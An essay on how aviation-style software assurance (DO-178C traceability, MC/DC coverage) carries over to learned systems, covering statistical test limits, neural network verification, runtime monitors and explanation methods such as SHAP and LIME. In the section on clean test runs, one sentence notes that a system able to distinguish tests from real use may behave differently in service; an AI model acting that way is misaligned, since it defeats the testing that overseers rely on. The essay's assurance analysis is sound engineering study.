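# What Explainability Adds to Trust in AI Systems Beyond Software Testing and Verification

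## How written software is assured, and what changes when behaviour is learned

A system is explainable if a given audience can understand the reasons for its behaviour. Many standards for artificial intelligence (AI) list explainability among the properties of a trustworthy system. Engineers establish trust in conventional software by writing down what the program must do, writing code that other engineers can read, and testing the code against the requirements. Much of this process assumes that a programmer wrote the rules the system follows, but a learned system gets its behaviour from parameters fitted to data. What an explanation could add depends on which parts of the conventional evidence are lost when behaviour is learned.

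Trusting a system means being willing to depend on it when its failure could do harm. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by French engineers and researchers, notes that in aviation, railways and cars this can mean depending on the system for one's life. Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system deserves trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. A person relies on a system by acting on its output, and may do so without trusting it because they have no alternative.

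Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system meets its requirements. Verification checks the system against its stated requirements. Validation checks that the system and the requirements themselves serve the intended use, so a program can pass verification but fail validation if its requirements were wrong. Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" to mean scoring a model repeatedly during training to help them adjust the training. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes this as an essentially different activity.

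### The chain of evidence in DO-178C

US and European aviation authorities accept the standard DO-178C as a way to show that airborne software is fit to fly. DO-178C dates from December 2011 and its predecessor, DO-178B, from December 1992, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guide *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014).

Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. The severity sets the software's level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. They then write high-level requirements, refine these into a design with low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and write the code. As they go, they record links in both directions, so an auditor can follow any requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check those lines, and the results, or follow any line of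 code back to the requirement that calls for it. According to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023), this traceability ensures that the code fulfils every requirement and contains nothing extra.

Reviewers check the design against the requirements and the code against the design. Testers write test cases from the requirements, covering both normal and abnormal inputs. Cases written from the code would check the code against itself, so they would miss any requirement the programmer forgot. Engineers can also prove some properties mathematically under DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C.

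Two coverage analyses follow the tests. Requirements coverage analysis checks whether every requirement has adequate tests, and structural coverage analysis measures how much of the code those tests ran. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide to the DO-178B rules, explains why the second analysis is necessary. Passing tests show that the intended functions work, but not that the program does nothing else, because nobody writes a requirement-based test for a function that nobody requested. If every requirement has its tests and some code has still never run, a requirement is missing, a test is weak, or the code performs an unrequested function that might run for the first time in flight.

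Testers also use coverage to decide when to stop. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski describes coverage as the limit the industry agreed on, because testing could otherwise go on longer than is reasonable.

At levels A to C, the tests must run every statement. At levels A and B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. NASA requires full MC/DC for its safety-critical software and lists car and nuclear standards that also use it.

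### An alarm with three conditions

An alarm might be required to sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet, is descending, and has its landing gear unlocked. These three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations.

| Row | Below 500 feet | Descending | Gear unlocked | Alarm | Role in MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | sounds | baseline |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | silent | shows the effect of altitude |
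| 3 | yes | no | yes | silent | shows the effect of descent |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | silent | shows the effect of the gear |
| 5 | no | no | yes | silent | |
| 6 | no | yes | no | silent | |
| 7 | yes | no | no | silent | |
| 8 | no | no | no | silent | |

Rows 1 and 2 differ only in altitude, and the alarm changes, so altitude matters by itself. Comparing row 1 with rows 3 and 4 shows the same for descent and for the gear. Four tests therefore satisfy MC/DC for three conditions, and in general a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1. The saving is small for three conditions, but a decision with 36 independent conditions has about 69 billion combinations. Testing them all at a hundred per second would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

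Rows 1 and 8 alone would satisfy a weaker measure, which requires only that each condition and the outcome be true at least once and false at least once. But a program with "or" typed in place of "and" would pass both tests. Row 2 would reveal the error, because the faulty program would sound the alarm when it should stay silent.

Suppose the programmer also left a fourth condition in the same line of code, a switch that silenced the alarm during bench trials. All four tests pass because the switch is off in each, and every statement has run. But MC/DC is incomplete because no test has turned the switch on. An engineer who investigates the gap finds the switch and can see from the trace links that no requirement calls for it.

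MC/DC also misses some errors. A program that should compare the altitude with 500 feet but uses 5,000 instead would pass tests at 100 and 10,000 feet. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend tests just below, exactly at and just above any threshold. This is good requirement-based testing, but MC/DC does not require it.

### The same chain for a trained detector

A neural network could replace the rule. It would receive images from a runway camera and raise an alarm when an image shows a person on the runway. A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, called neurons, joined by connections that each have a number, called a weight. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples.

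The requirement is already a problem, because an altitude of 500 feet is a number but "person" has no definition in terms of pixels. Delseny and colleagues look up the related word "pedestrian" in the dictionary. Its definition, "a person going on foot", leaves out wheelchair users, "person" leads to "human", and none of the definitions is precise enough to code. They conclude that the training data must count as part of the specification and must meet the demands on one, such as correctness and completeness. This standard is hard to meet, because ten thousand labelled images specify the right answer only for those images, and training determines the answer for every other image.

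Traceability fails more completely. A network may contain millions of weights, different images use different subsets of them, and none derives from physics or from a requirement, so nobody can say which weight implements which clause. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), who examined DO-178C's objectives for such networks in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, conclude that the traceability objectives are unachievable for the model itself. They also rule out treating a file of weights as a "parameter data item", the category DO-178C uses for configuration tables. The standard requires engineers to verify all the behaviour that results from such a table's contents, which is practical for a short list of settings but not for a large network.

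*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report for EASA, the European aviation regulator, which calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". This means that the written requirement no longer determines what answer a learned model will give. A detector with frozen weights can still give the same answer to the same image every time, and Durand and colleagues confine their proposal to models that do. Systems that sample their outputs, as language models commonly do, add a further difficulty, because a repeated test may give a different result.

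Learned behaviour makes review harder for the same reason it makes traceability harder. A colleague can read the alarm rule and spot an "or" where an "and" belongs, but cannot tell from reading a file of weights whether it is accurate or consistent. Reviewers can still read the training code and inspect the image labels, so their work moves from the finished logic to the code and data that produced it.

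Structural coverage remains easy to achieve but becomes meaningless. The program that runs a network performs the same multiplications and additions for every image, and the choices that a written program would make in its branches are encoded in the weights. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured coverage on 15 networks for tasks from reading digits to steering cars. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the code for every network, and a single input was enough for most. If the training images mostly showed people in high-visibility jackets, the detector might respond to jackets and miss a person in a dark coat. This fault is the learned counterpart of the forgotten bench switch, but full code coverage would not reveal it.

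Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. Their neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output passes a chosen threshold on at least one test, and for the same ten inputs it never exceeded 34%. Many variants followed, including a version of MC/DC for networks that *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) evaluates. These measures have not taken on the role that coverage has in DO-178C. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), Kim, Humbatova and colleagues examined a leading measure that gives tests a higher score when they spread out the neurons' outputs. Two tests that drive a neuron to +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two tests at +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the larger test suite gets a lower score. The measure's designers proposed counting only increases, but the score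 then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The measure also has no maximum, so it gives testers no stopping point.

Coverage criteria are no better at detecting faults in language models. In *Antidote or Placebo*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven criteria on five models. The criteria tracked simple diversity in the test inputs fairly well, but inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise. This suggests that the criteria respond to novelty and hardly at all to faults.

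A deeper obstacle than the choice of formula is that a neuron traces to no requirement. Under DO-178C, exercising code means running it and comparing its behaviour with the requirement it traces to, so an engineer who finds an inactive neuron has nothing to compare it with. This removes the usual evidence for innocuity. The FAA uses that term, in proposed certification principles that Delseny and colleagues summarise, for the requirement that any part of the implementation not needed for the intended behaviour must have no unacceptable effect on safety.

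Formal proof is still possible for small neural networks. Researchers have proved safety properties of a network built for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit for such methods at a few thousand neurons. A proof also requires the property to be stated mathematically, which is far easier for distances and headings than for what counts as a person in a photograph.

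The upper end of the chain is much less affected. Engineers can still derive the detector's requirements from the aircraft's. Ashmore and colleagues give a similar example, in which the requirements for a classifier of British road signs follow from those for a self-driving car meant for Britain. Engineers can also set a maximum failure rate. In an illustrative hazard analysis by Durand and colleagues, failure to detect a runway is a Level C failure, allowed at most once in 10,000 approaches. A separate team can then test the model on images that its developers never saw, though the number of images needed to show a very low failure rate is a serious limit. DO-178C applies unchanged to the ordinary software around the model, including any monitor that bounds its output.

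This is enough for some uses. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements. DO-178C sets no objectives for such requirements at Level D, where a failure would have only minor effects, so every objective that does apply at that level can be met. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that other work has reached Level C for selected applications, such as classifying runway signs, and cites a review that found no single method sufficient at all levels. The broken links therefore start to matter at the levels where the standard requires evidence about the inside of the program.

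Engineers disagree about how to respond to the traceability problem. Dmitriev and colleagues regard it as one aspect of a wider problem of explainability, which suggests that better insight into models might restore traceability. Durand and colleagues hold that explanations may help developers with debugging but are unnecessary for certification, which should judge the performance of the whole system, much as it does for hardware. But Hayhurst and colleagues justified structural coverage by arguing that the statistical methods that work for physical devices do not work for software. Treating a network like hardware brings back those methods, and unrequested functions are then found only if the test data happen to reveal them.

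### Written does not mean readable

Few people, if any, understand a whole avionics system, so written software and learned models do not differ simply in whether people can understand them. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in the Level A software of five airborne units. More than 16,000 of them had a single condition, but 77 had more than ten and two had at least 36, which is too many to take in at a glance. Computers also run compiled instructions rather than the source code that engineers read, and tests that cover every statement of the source code may cover three-quarters or less of those instructions. DO-178C provides something more modest than an understanding of the whole system. It divides the system into pieces small enough for someone to check, each with a requirement to check it against.

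Some learned models can be checked in the same way. Delseny and colleagues describe linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add the results, as easy to interpret but poor at complex problems. A small decision tree, which is a learned sequence of yes-or-no questions, could reproduce the landing-gear alarm exactly. A reviewer could read the tree, and the four MC/DC tests would apply to it just as they do to the written rule.

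It would still matter that the tree was learned from data. Suppose every aircraft below 500 feet in the training flights was also descending. The tree could then leave out the descent condition and still fit every example, and more examples from the same flights would not reveal the omission. A reviewer reading the tree would notice at once that the condition was missing. Testing row 3 of the truth table would also reveal the fault, but only because someone had written the requirement that row 3 was derived from.

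## How far testing and verification reach for learned systems

Engineers can gather a good deal of evidence about a network even when they cannot interpret it. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) collects the criteria that earlier work sets for AI in critical systems, including formal verification, statistical validation where proof is impractical, a measure of the network's uncertainty, monitoring in operation, and explainable decisions. Only the last of these requires an explanation, so what it adds depends on how much evidence the others can provide.

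### What a run of clean tests supports

Black-box testing judges a system only by its outputs for chosen inputs. Suppose the runway detector handles 3,000 labelled images without an error. Let p be its true failure rate, meaning the chance that it gets a randomly chosen image wrong. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

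(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 3,000 tests, the limit is 0.1%. If the true failure rate were higher, the chance of running 3,000 tests without a failure would be less than 5%.

Stronger claims require proportionally more tests. Durand and colleagues set an illustrative target of at most one missed runway in 10,000 approaches. Supporting it would take 30,000 approaches without a miss. A single error among the 3,000 images would raise the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

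The calculation assumes that the testers drew their images at random from those the detector will receive in use, and judged every answer correctly. It also assumes that the system behaves in use as it did in the tests, which may not hold for a system that can distinguish tests from real use.

The first assumption fails easily. Suppose 2% of the images in service show a situation missing from the test set, such as a wet runway at dusk, and the detector gets half of these wrong. Even if it makes no other mistakes, its true failure rate is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. This is ten times the limit that the testers correctly calculated, because that limit applies only to the situations they sampled. Adding more daylight images would make the result more misleading, because three million clean tests would support a limit of one in a million while the true rate stayed at 1%. A random sample of 3,000 images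 from real use would have exposed the fault, since it would have contained about 60 dusk images and 30 errors.

Bensalem and colleagues express the same point as a formula, which defines the failure rate as the total frequency in use of the inputs that the network gets wrong. Engineers call the frequencies of all possible inputs the operational profile. The failure rate therefore depends on the profile as well as the network, so the same detector can have a rate near zero on one profile and 1% on another.

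If the team thinks of dusk, it can collect dusk images and test them. It can't do this for situations that nobody thinks of, and Bensalem and colleagues note that engineers turn to machine learning precisely where the environment is open and changing, as in city traffic. ISO/PAS 21448, a car industry standard, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), Tambon, Laberge and colleagues credit it with raising the problem that an algorithm can work as its developers trained it but not as they intended. They add that the standard offers no strict criteria for problems specific to machine learning, such as inputs unlike the training data.

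### Right once and right every time

Passing a test is weaker evidence when a system samples its outputs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 language models give correct answers to 544 questions that are easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the models attempted them repeatedly.

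The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they succeeded at least once in every family. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models.

Some of this drop is expected. A model that is right 97% of the time on independent tries gets four in a row right about 89% of the time. But a single-try score doesn't show the drop, and a business that runs the same task hundreds of times a day will notice it. The models could evidently do these tasks, so a tester who asked each question once would have recorded many passes that might have been failures on a second try.

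These scores do not estimate how often the models fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the exam over-represents known weaknesses. Like the daylight images, the exam questions differ from real use, but they make the models look worse rather than better. The results locate the weakness fairly well. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

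### Very low failure rates

Aviation needs far lower failure rates than one in a thousand. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such rates in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, or once every ten billion hours on average. A single copy would take about 1.14 million years of testing, on average, to fail once. Testing ten thousand copies at once would still take 114 years, and such equipment is so expensive that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

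Repairing faults and extrapolating from the improvement does not help much. Butler and Finelli examined the failure records of six programs that had become more reliable with every repair. They extended the trends to the required level of reliability and calculated that the last bug that needed removing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they are no more deadly than human drivers, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a fatal failure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Strictly, the result applies only to one fixed version of the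 software, and retraining a network can change any of its weights.

These limits also apply to ordinary programs, which were Butler and Finelli's subject. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), which also concerns such programs, examines testing, records of past repairs, redundancy and good engineering practice as grounds for confidence. It finds that combining these sources supports stronger claims than any one alone, but that the result often falls several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level. But as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, another part of the standard recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

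Conventional software is certified anyway because engineers rely on evidence from its design, such as the traceability, review and structural coverage that DO-178C requires. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) explain that good practice aims to keep faults out altogether, so it raises the probability that a program is perfect and will never fail. It does not show that an imperfect program fails less than once in a billion hours. They also complain that the profession has collected little hard evidence that the practices work. For instance, nobody records how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

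The same statistical limit applies to learned systems, which offer much less evidence beyond test results. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that the argument from possible perfection carries over to machine learning, because "the failures are too easy to find" and the model usually lacks a specification that it could meet perfectly. The lack of design evidence therefore matters most for the strictest requirements, where more testing cannot make up for it.

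Since 1993, cheaper computing has made it possible to simulate very long tests. Littlewood and Strigini note this in their retrospective, but add that doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to whatever judges the answers. For the runway detector, the judge would be a person labelling photographs or a simulator that generated the scene, and either can be wrong more often than once in a billion images.

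### What a proof about a neural network covers

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region without sampling any of them. Researchers have compared tools for producing such proofs in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each task consists of a network, a time limit and a property. The property has a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must then meet.

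A network satisfies a robustness property for an image if its answer stays correct as long as no pixel value changes by more than a small amount. One group of tasks uses colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and allows a change of 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale. If each of the 3,072 values in such an image can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, the image has 3³⁰⁷² variants, a number with more than 1,400 digits. A proof covers all of these variants, which are far too many to test individually.

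Other input-output properties set ranges for physical quantities. For example, Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Some of the properties for these networks require the estimate to lie within an expected range whenever the readings lie within given ranges.

The tool searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the first condition and violates the second. It finds one, proves that none exists, or stops without an answer. The best tools calculate bounds on the output and split the problem when the bounds are too loose.

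A tiny network shows the method. Its input x lies between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, a second outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, and the network adds the two. The tool has to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the tool's first bound on the sum is 2, which is too high to prove the property. The tool then splits the input range at zero. In each half, one neuron outputs 0 and the other outputs at most 1, so the sum is at most 1 and the property is proved. Each neuron that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases, so the tool may run out of time on a large network.

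In 2026 the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network entered was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It appears to be far larger than the practical limit of a few thousand neurons given in *Bounding the Black Box*, but difficulty also depends on how much of the input may vary, and some of the VGG-16 properties change only one pixel out of about 50,000. Bensalem and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a method limits either the number of neurons or the number of inputs that can change.

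Some of the other tasks became feasible because researchers made the networks smaller or proved something about only one part of a system. Two vision transformers, relatives of the networks behind modern language models, have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and they classify about 60% of images correctly. In a set of language tasks, a language model converts each sentence into numbers, and a much smaller network, with about 4,000 parameters, then sorts the sentences into two classes. The proof covers only the smaller network.

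Developers can also train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but training for more robustness lowers its accuracy. One such network, trained to tolerate changes of 2/255, classified 84% of test images correctly and was provably robust on 66% of them. When it was trained to tolerate changes of 8/255, these figures fell to 57% and 35%.

Verification tools are software and have bugs too. The competition organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for the tool in fourth place. They hope eventually to require each tool to output its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

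Even a correct robustness proof covers only the neighbourhood of the image it starts from. With ten thousand proofs, whether the neighbourhoods represent real use is again a sampling question. The neighbourhoods can also be very small. In tasks based on an indoor robot's camera, they cover camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. A detector that responds to high-visibility jackets could pass every robustness check, because a slight change to each pixel does not remove the jacket.

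The runway team wants to prove that the alarm sounds whenever an image shows a person. The condition on the output is easy to write, but the condition on the input would have to pick out, from all possible arrays of pixel values, exactly those that show a person. Anyone who could write that condition would already have a perfect detector and would not need to train one. "Recognises a pedestrian" fails as a formal property for the same reason.

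Some researchers use a second network in place of the missing condition. In one group of competition tasks, a generator network produces pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. Verification tools check that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance for every picture the generator can produce within the permitted settings. How well the result applies to real roads depends on how well the pictures represent them, which engineers have to check by observation.

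Proofs are more useful for networks with a few physical inputs. In one group of tasks, two to six numbers describe each control system, and the tools check a safety condition for every state within fixed bounds. The designers could write the whole requirement in those numbers, so the property checked is exactly what they wanted, provided their model of the system's physics is accurate.

### Neuron coverage as a sign that tests are sufficient

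Neither samples nor proofs cover every relevant situation, so testers want a way to tell whether their test set is broad enough. Researchers hoped neuron coverage would provide one, but experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues are evidence against this.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that neuron coverage may have no correlation with the property that testers care about. A programmer gives each variable and statement in a program a meaning, but neurons have no clear meaning as variables, and layers do not correspond to statements.

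The jacket-dependent detector shows how this could happen. Test images of workers in bright jackets activate the neurons that respond to jackets, and the other test images activate the rest. The detector also needs to be tested on an image of a person in a dark coat, but that image might not activate any neurons that the earlier images didn't. Coverage would then stay the same, and the testers would have no reason to think the image was worth adding. Measuring coverage may still help a team notice that its tests are too alike, but it can't show that the team has tested enough.

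### Monitoring in operation

Engineers can also accept that testing will miss some failures and try to catch them in service. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a learned one while it runs. It might compare the detector's output with radar, flag images that look unlike the training data, or keep a steering command within fixed limits. Engineers can write and verify the code that enforces such limits as ordinary software, without knowing why the network produced a given command.

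In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini advised designers of complex programs to put safety functions in separate, simple subsystems and to make safety monitors as independent as possible of the main controls. Designers then need not rely on any single complex program to have an extremely low failure rate. British nuclear guidance of the time took this approach, telling engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however well it was built.

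A monitor adds more if it fails at different times from the system it checks. Suppose the detector and the monitor each fail on one image in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one image in a million, but if the two systems fail on the same images, the combined rate stays at one in 1,000. Butler and Finelli concluded that, for separately written versions of the same program, experiments cannot establish independence at very low failure rates. A monitor trained on the same daylight images as the detector may well fail at dusk too.

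Monitors that look for unfamiliar images are usually statistical or learned components themselves, so they also miss some cases and raise false alarms, and the 3/n limit applies to them too. The system can also give a wrong answer for an image that closely resembles the training data. And an alarm helps only if the system has something safe to do next. A crew on approach can abandon the landing and go around, but a car has no equally safe choice when its monitor flags a camera image on a motorway.

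Monitoring also produces records of real use, which have the right operational profile by definition. Bensalem and colleagues propose using these records to estimate the probability that a system will run without failure over a given period, such as the next hour. However, the public is already exposed to the risk while the records are being collected, and the estimate depends on knowing which outputs were wrong. A false alarm on an empty runway is easy to identify afterwards, but a missed person does not appear in the detector's log and is counted only if another sensor or a human observer noticed them.

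## What counts as an explanation, and when it is true of the system

Tests, proofs and monitors show what a system does, while an explanation gives a reason why. That reason may be the one that produced the output, or it may just be a good reason for the same output. An engineer who confuses the two can end up trusting a system that works quite differently from its description.

### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

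Writers on AI use these words inconsistently. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a specification on explainability from two international standards bodies, acknowledges this. It treats explainability as relative to an audience, so a system can be explainable to its developers but not to its users.

Transparency means giving people appropriate information about a system, such as its data sources, performance, limitations and design choices. The makers of the runway detector could publish all of this, along with every weight, without anyone knowing why a particular image set off the alarm.

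ISO/IEC treats interpretability as another name for explainability, while noting that some people distinguish them. It defines a narrower term, intrinsic interpretability, for a model whose structure or content holds its decision process in an intelligible form. Access to a model's structure is not enough to make it intrinsically interpretable. ISO/IEC gives the example of millions of parameters, which are usually not intelligible.

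"Black box" can mean that a system is closed, so outsiders can obtain only its outputs, or that it is opaque, meaning it is not intrinsically interpretable. A neural network with published weights is open but opaque. A small decision tree behind an online service is closed but not opaque, because anyone who obtained the tree could read it.

### Rationales and justifications

ISO/IEC defines a rationale as the information, or analysis of it, on which a system based its decision. It defines a justification as information that would be sufficient to reach that decision, whether or not it affected the system. Either counts as an explanation when expressed in a form people can understand.

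Suppose the detector sounds the alarm for a worker in an orange jacket, and an engineer wants to know whether it responds to people or to jackets. "A figure with a head and two arms is standing on the runway" is a justification. It is true of the picture, and it supports the alarm whichever of the two the detector responds to. "The orange patch raised the score" is a rationale if the patch did in fact raise the score.

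Probability theory shows why the difference matters. The engineer should update the odds that the detector depends on jackets as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(explanation if it depends on jackets) / P(explanation if it recognises people)

A program that writes justifications by describing the picture would produce the same sentence in both cases, so the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. A method that reports true rationales would give different answers in the two cases, so its answer is evidence about the system.

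Justifications are still useful. An air traffic controller who reads that a figure is standing on the runway can check the picture to see whether the alarm is right, and may need nothing more. ISO/IEC accepts that explanations for end users may favour comprehension over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. But an explanation designed that way doesn't belong in an assurance file as evidence of how the detector works.

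### Accuracy of the explanation and accuracy of the decision

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, separates four requirements that people often treat as one. An explainable system should supply reasons, and its audience should understand them. The reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced its output, which the report calls explanation accuracy. The system should also operate only in the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output.

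Whether an explanation is true does not depend on whether the decision is right. Suppose the detector sounds the alarm for the worker in orange because of the bright jacket. The decision is right, but an explanation that the detector recognised a human figure would be false. If it stays silent for a person in a dark coat, the decision is wrong, but it would be true to explain that the image contains no bright jacket. The second explanation would be far more useful to the engineer than the first.

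ISO/IEC also defines behavioural accuracy as how well the decisions people expect from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. This is easier to measure because it requires only outputs, but it is weaker evidence of how the system works. If every person in the test images wears a jacket, "it responds to people" and "it responds to jackets" both predict every decision correctly. Phillips and colleagues likewise warn that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still mislead.

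ISO/IEC calls an explanation local if it covers a single output and global if it covers the whole system. Assurance requires global claims because it concerns the full range of operating conditions, but many popular methods produce local explanations. Some tools build a global summary from local explanations, but this has the same sampling problem as testing. Neither explaining nor testing the system's outputs on 3,000 daylight images shows how it behaves at dusk.

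### How explanation methods work

An inherently interpretable model, such as the decision tree for the landing-gear alarm, needs no separate explanation. The whole tree is a global explanation, and the path of one input through it is a local one. Regression models and short lists of rules work similarly. Phillips and colleagues report that some researchers consider such models less accurate, while the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that in many cases they need not be. The rules also have to use inputs that make sense to a reviewer, such as altitude rather than the brightness of one pixel among thousands.

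Engineers use post-hoc methods to explain opaque models. Two popular ones, SHAP and LIME, assign each input feature a share of the credit for an output. A small example shows what these shares mean. Let a be 1 if an image contains a human figure and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if it contains a bright jacket and 0 otherwise. Two detectors, f and h, each calculate a score from a and b and sound an alarm if the score is 15 or more.

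| Figure (a) | Jacket (b) | f = 10a + 20ab | h = 20a + 10b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30, alarm | 30, alarm |
| 1 | 0 | 10, silent | 20, alarm |
| 0 | 1 | 0, silent | 10, silent |
| 0 | 0 | 0, silent | 0, silent |

SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The calculation starts from a baseline, here a = b = 0, and adds the features one at a time. For detector f and a worker in a jacket, adding the figure first raises the score by 10, and the jacket then adds 20. If the jacket comes first, it adds nothing, and the figure then adds 30. Averaging over both orders gives the figure (10 + 30)/2 = 20 and the jacket (20 + 0)/2 = 10. The two values add up to 30, the full difference from the baseline.

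For detector h, the figure adds 20 and the jacket adds 10 in either order. The two detectors therefore have identical Shapley values for this image, although f misses a person in a dark coat and h does not. They also differ on a jacket with nobody in it (a = 0, b = 1), which scores 0 on f and 10 on h. The attribution correctly divides the 30 points, but it doesn't show how either detector behaves on any other image. Explaining the dark-coat image would reveal the difference, but so would running the detectors on it, and in both cases someone has to think of the image first.

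The values also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a figure without a jacket (a = 1, b = 0), the figure gets no credit, and the jacket gets 20 points under f and 10 under h. A user who doesn't know the baseline cannot interpret the values. For large models, SHAP tools usually work from a sample of feature combinations, because even 20 features have more than a million.

LIME instead fits a simple model to the system's outputs for inputs near the one in question. For an image, it divides the picture into patches, blacks out different sets of them, and records the score for each variant. It then finds the simple model L, usually a linear one, that minimises

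Σ w(x′) × [f(x′) − L(x′)]² + a penalty for complexity

Here x′ stands for each variant, and variants closer to the original get a larger weight w(x′). The coefficients of L are the explanation.

The result depends on what counts as close. With all four rows of the table weighted equally and no penalty, the best linear fit to f gives the figure 20 and the jacket 10, the same as the Shapley values. If the fit uses only the original image and the two variants that lack one feature, the figure gets 30 and the jacket 20. Both calculations are correct, but no linear model can reproduce the term 20ab, so the choice of neighbourhood determines how the fit differs from f.

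LIME and the general version of SHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box analysis looks for meaningful features inside the network. One common tool for language models is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers name each feature by studying the inputs that activate it. They can then strengthen or suppress a feature and see whether the output changes. This comes closer to testing a rationale directly, because it changes the supposed cause and measures the effect, though the feature's name could still be wrong.

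### Tests of faithfulness

A saliency map shades each pixel of an image by its importance to the model's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that people can't judge these maps by eye. A map that describes what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. To test this, the researchers replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and redrew the maps at each step. Maps from simple gradients and GradCAM changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomized.

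They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any trained model.

The picture produced by a method called integrated gradients still showed a bird's outline after the researchers had randomised several of the model's layers, but its pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. An analyst could easily have mistaken the picture for a genuine explanation.

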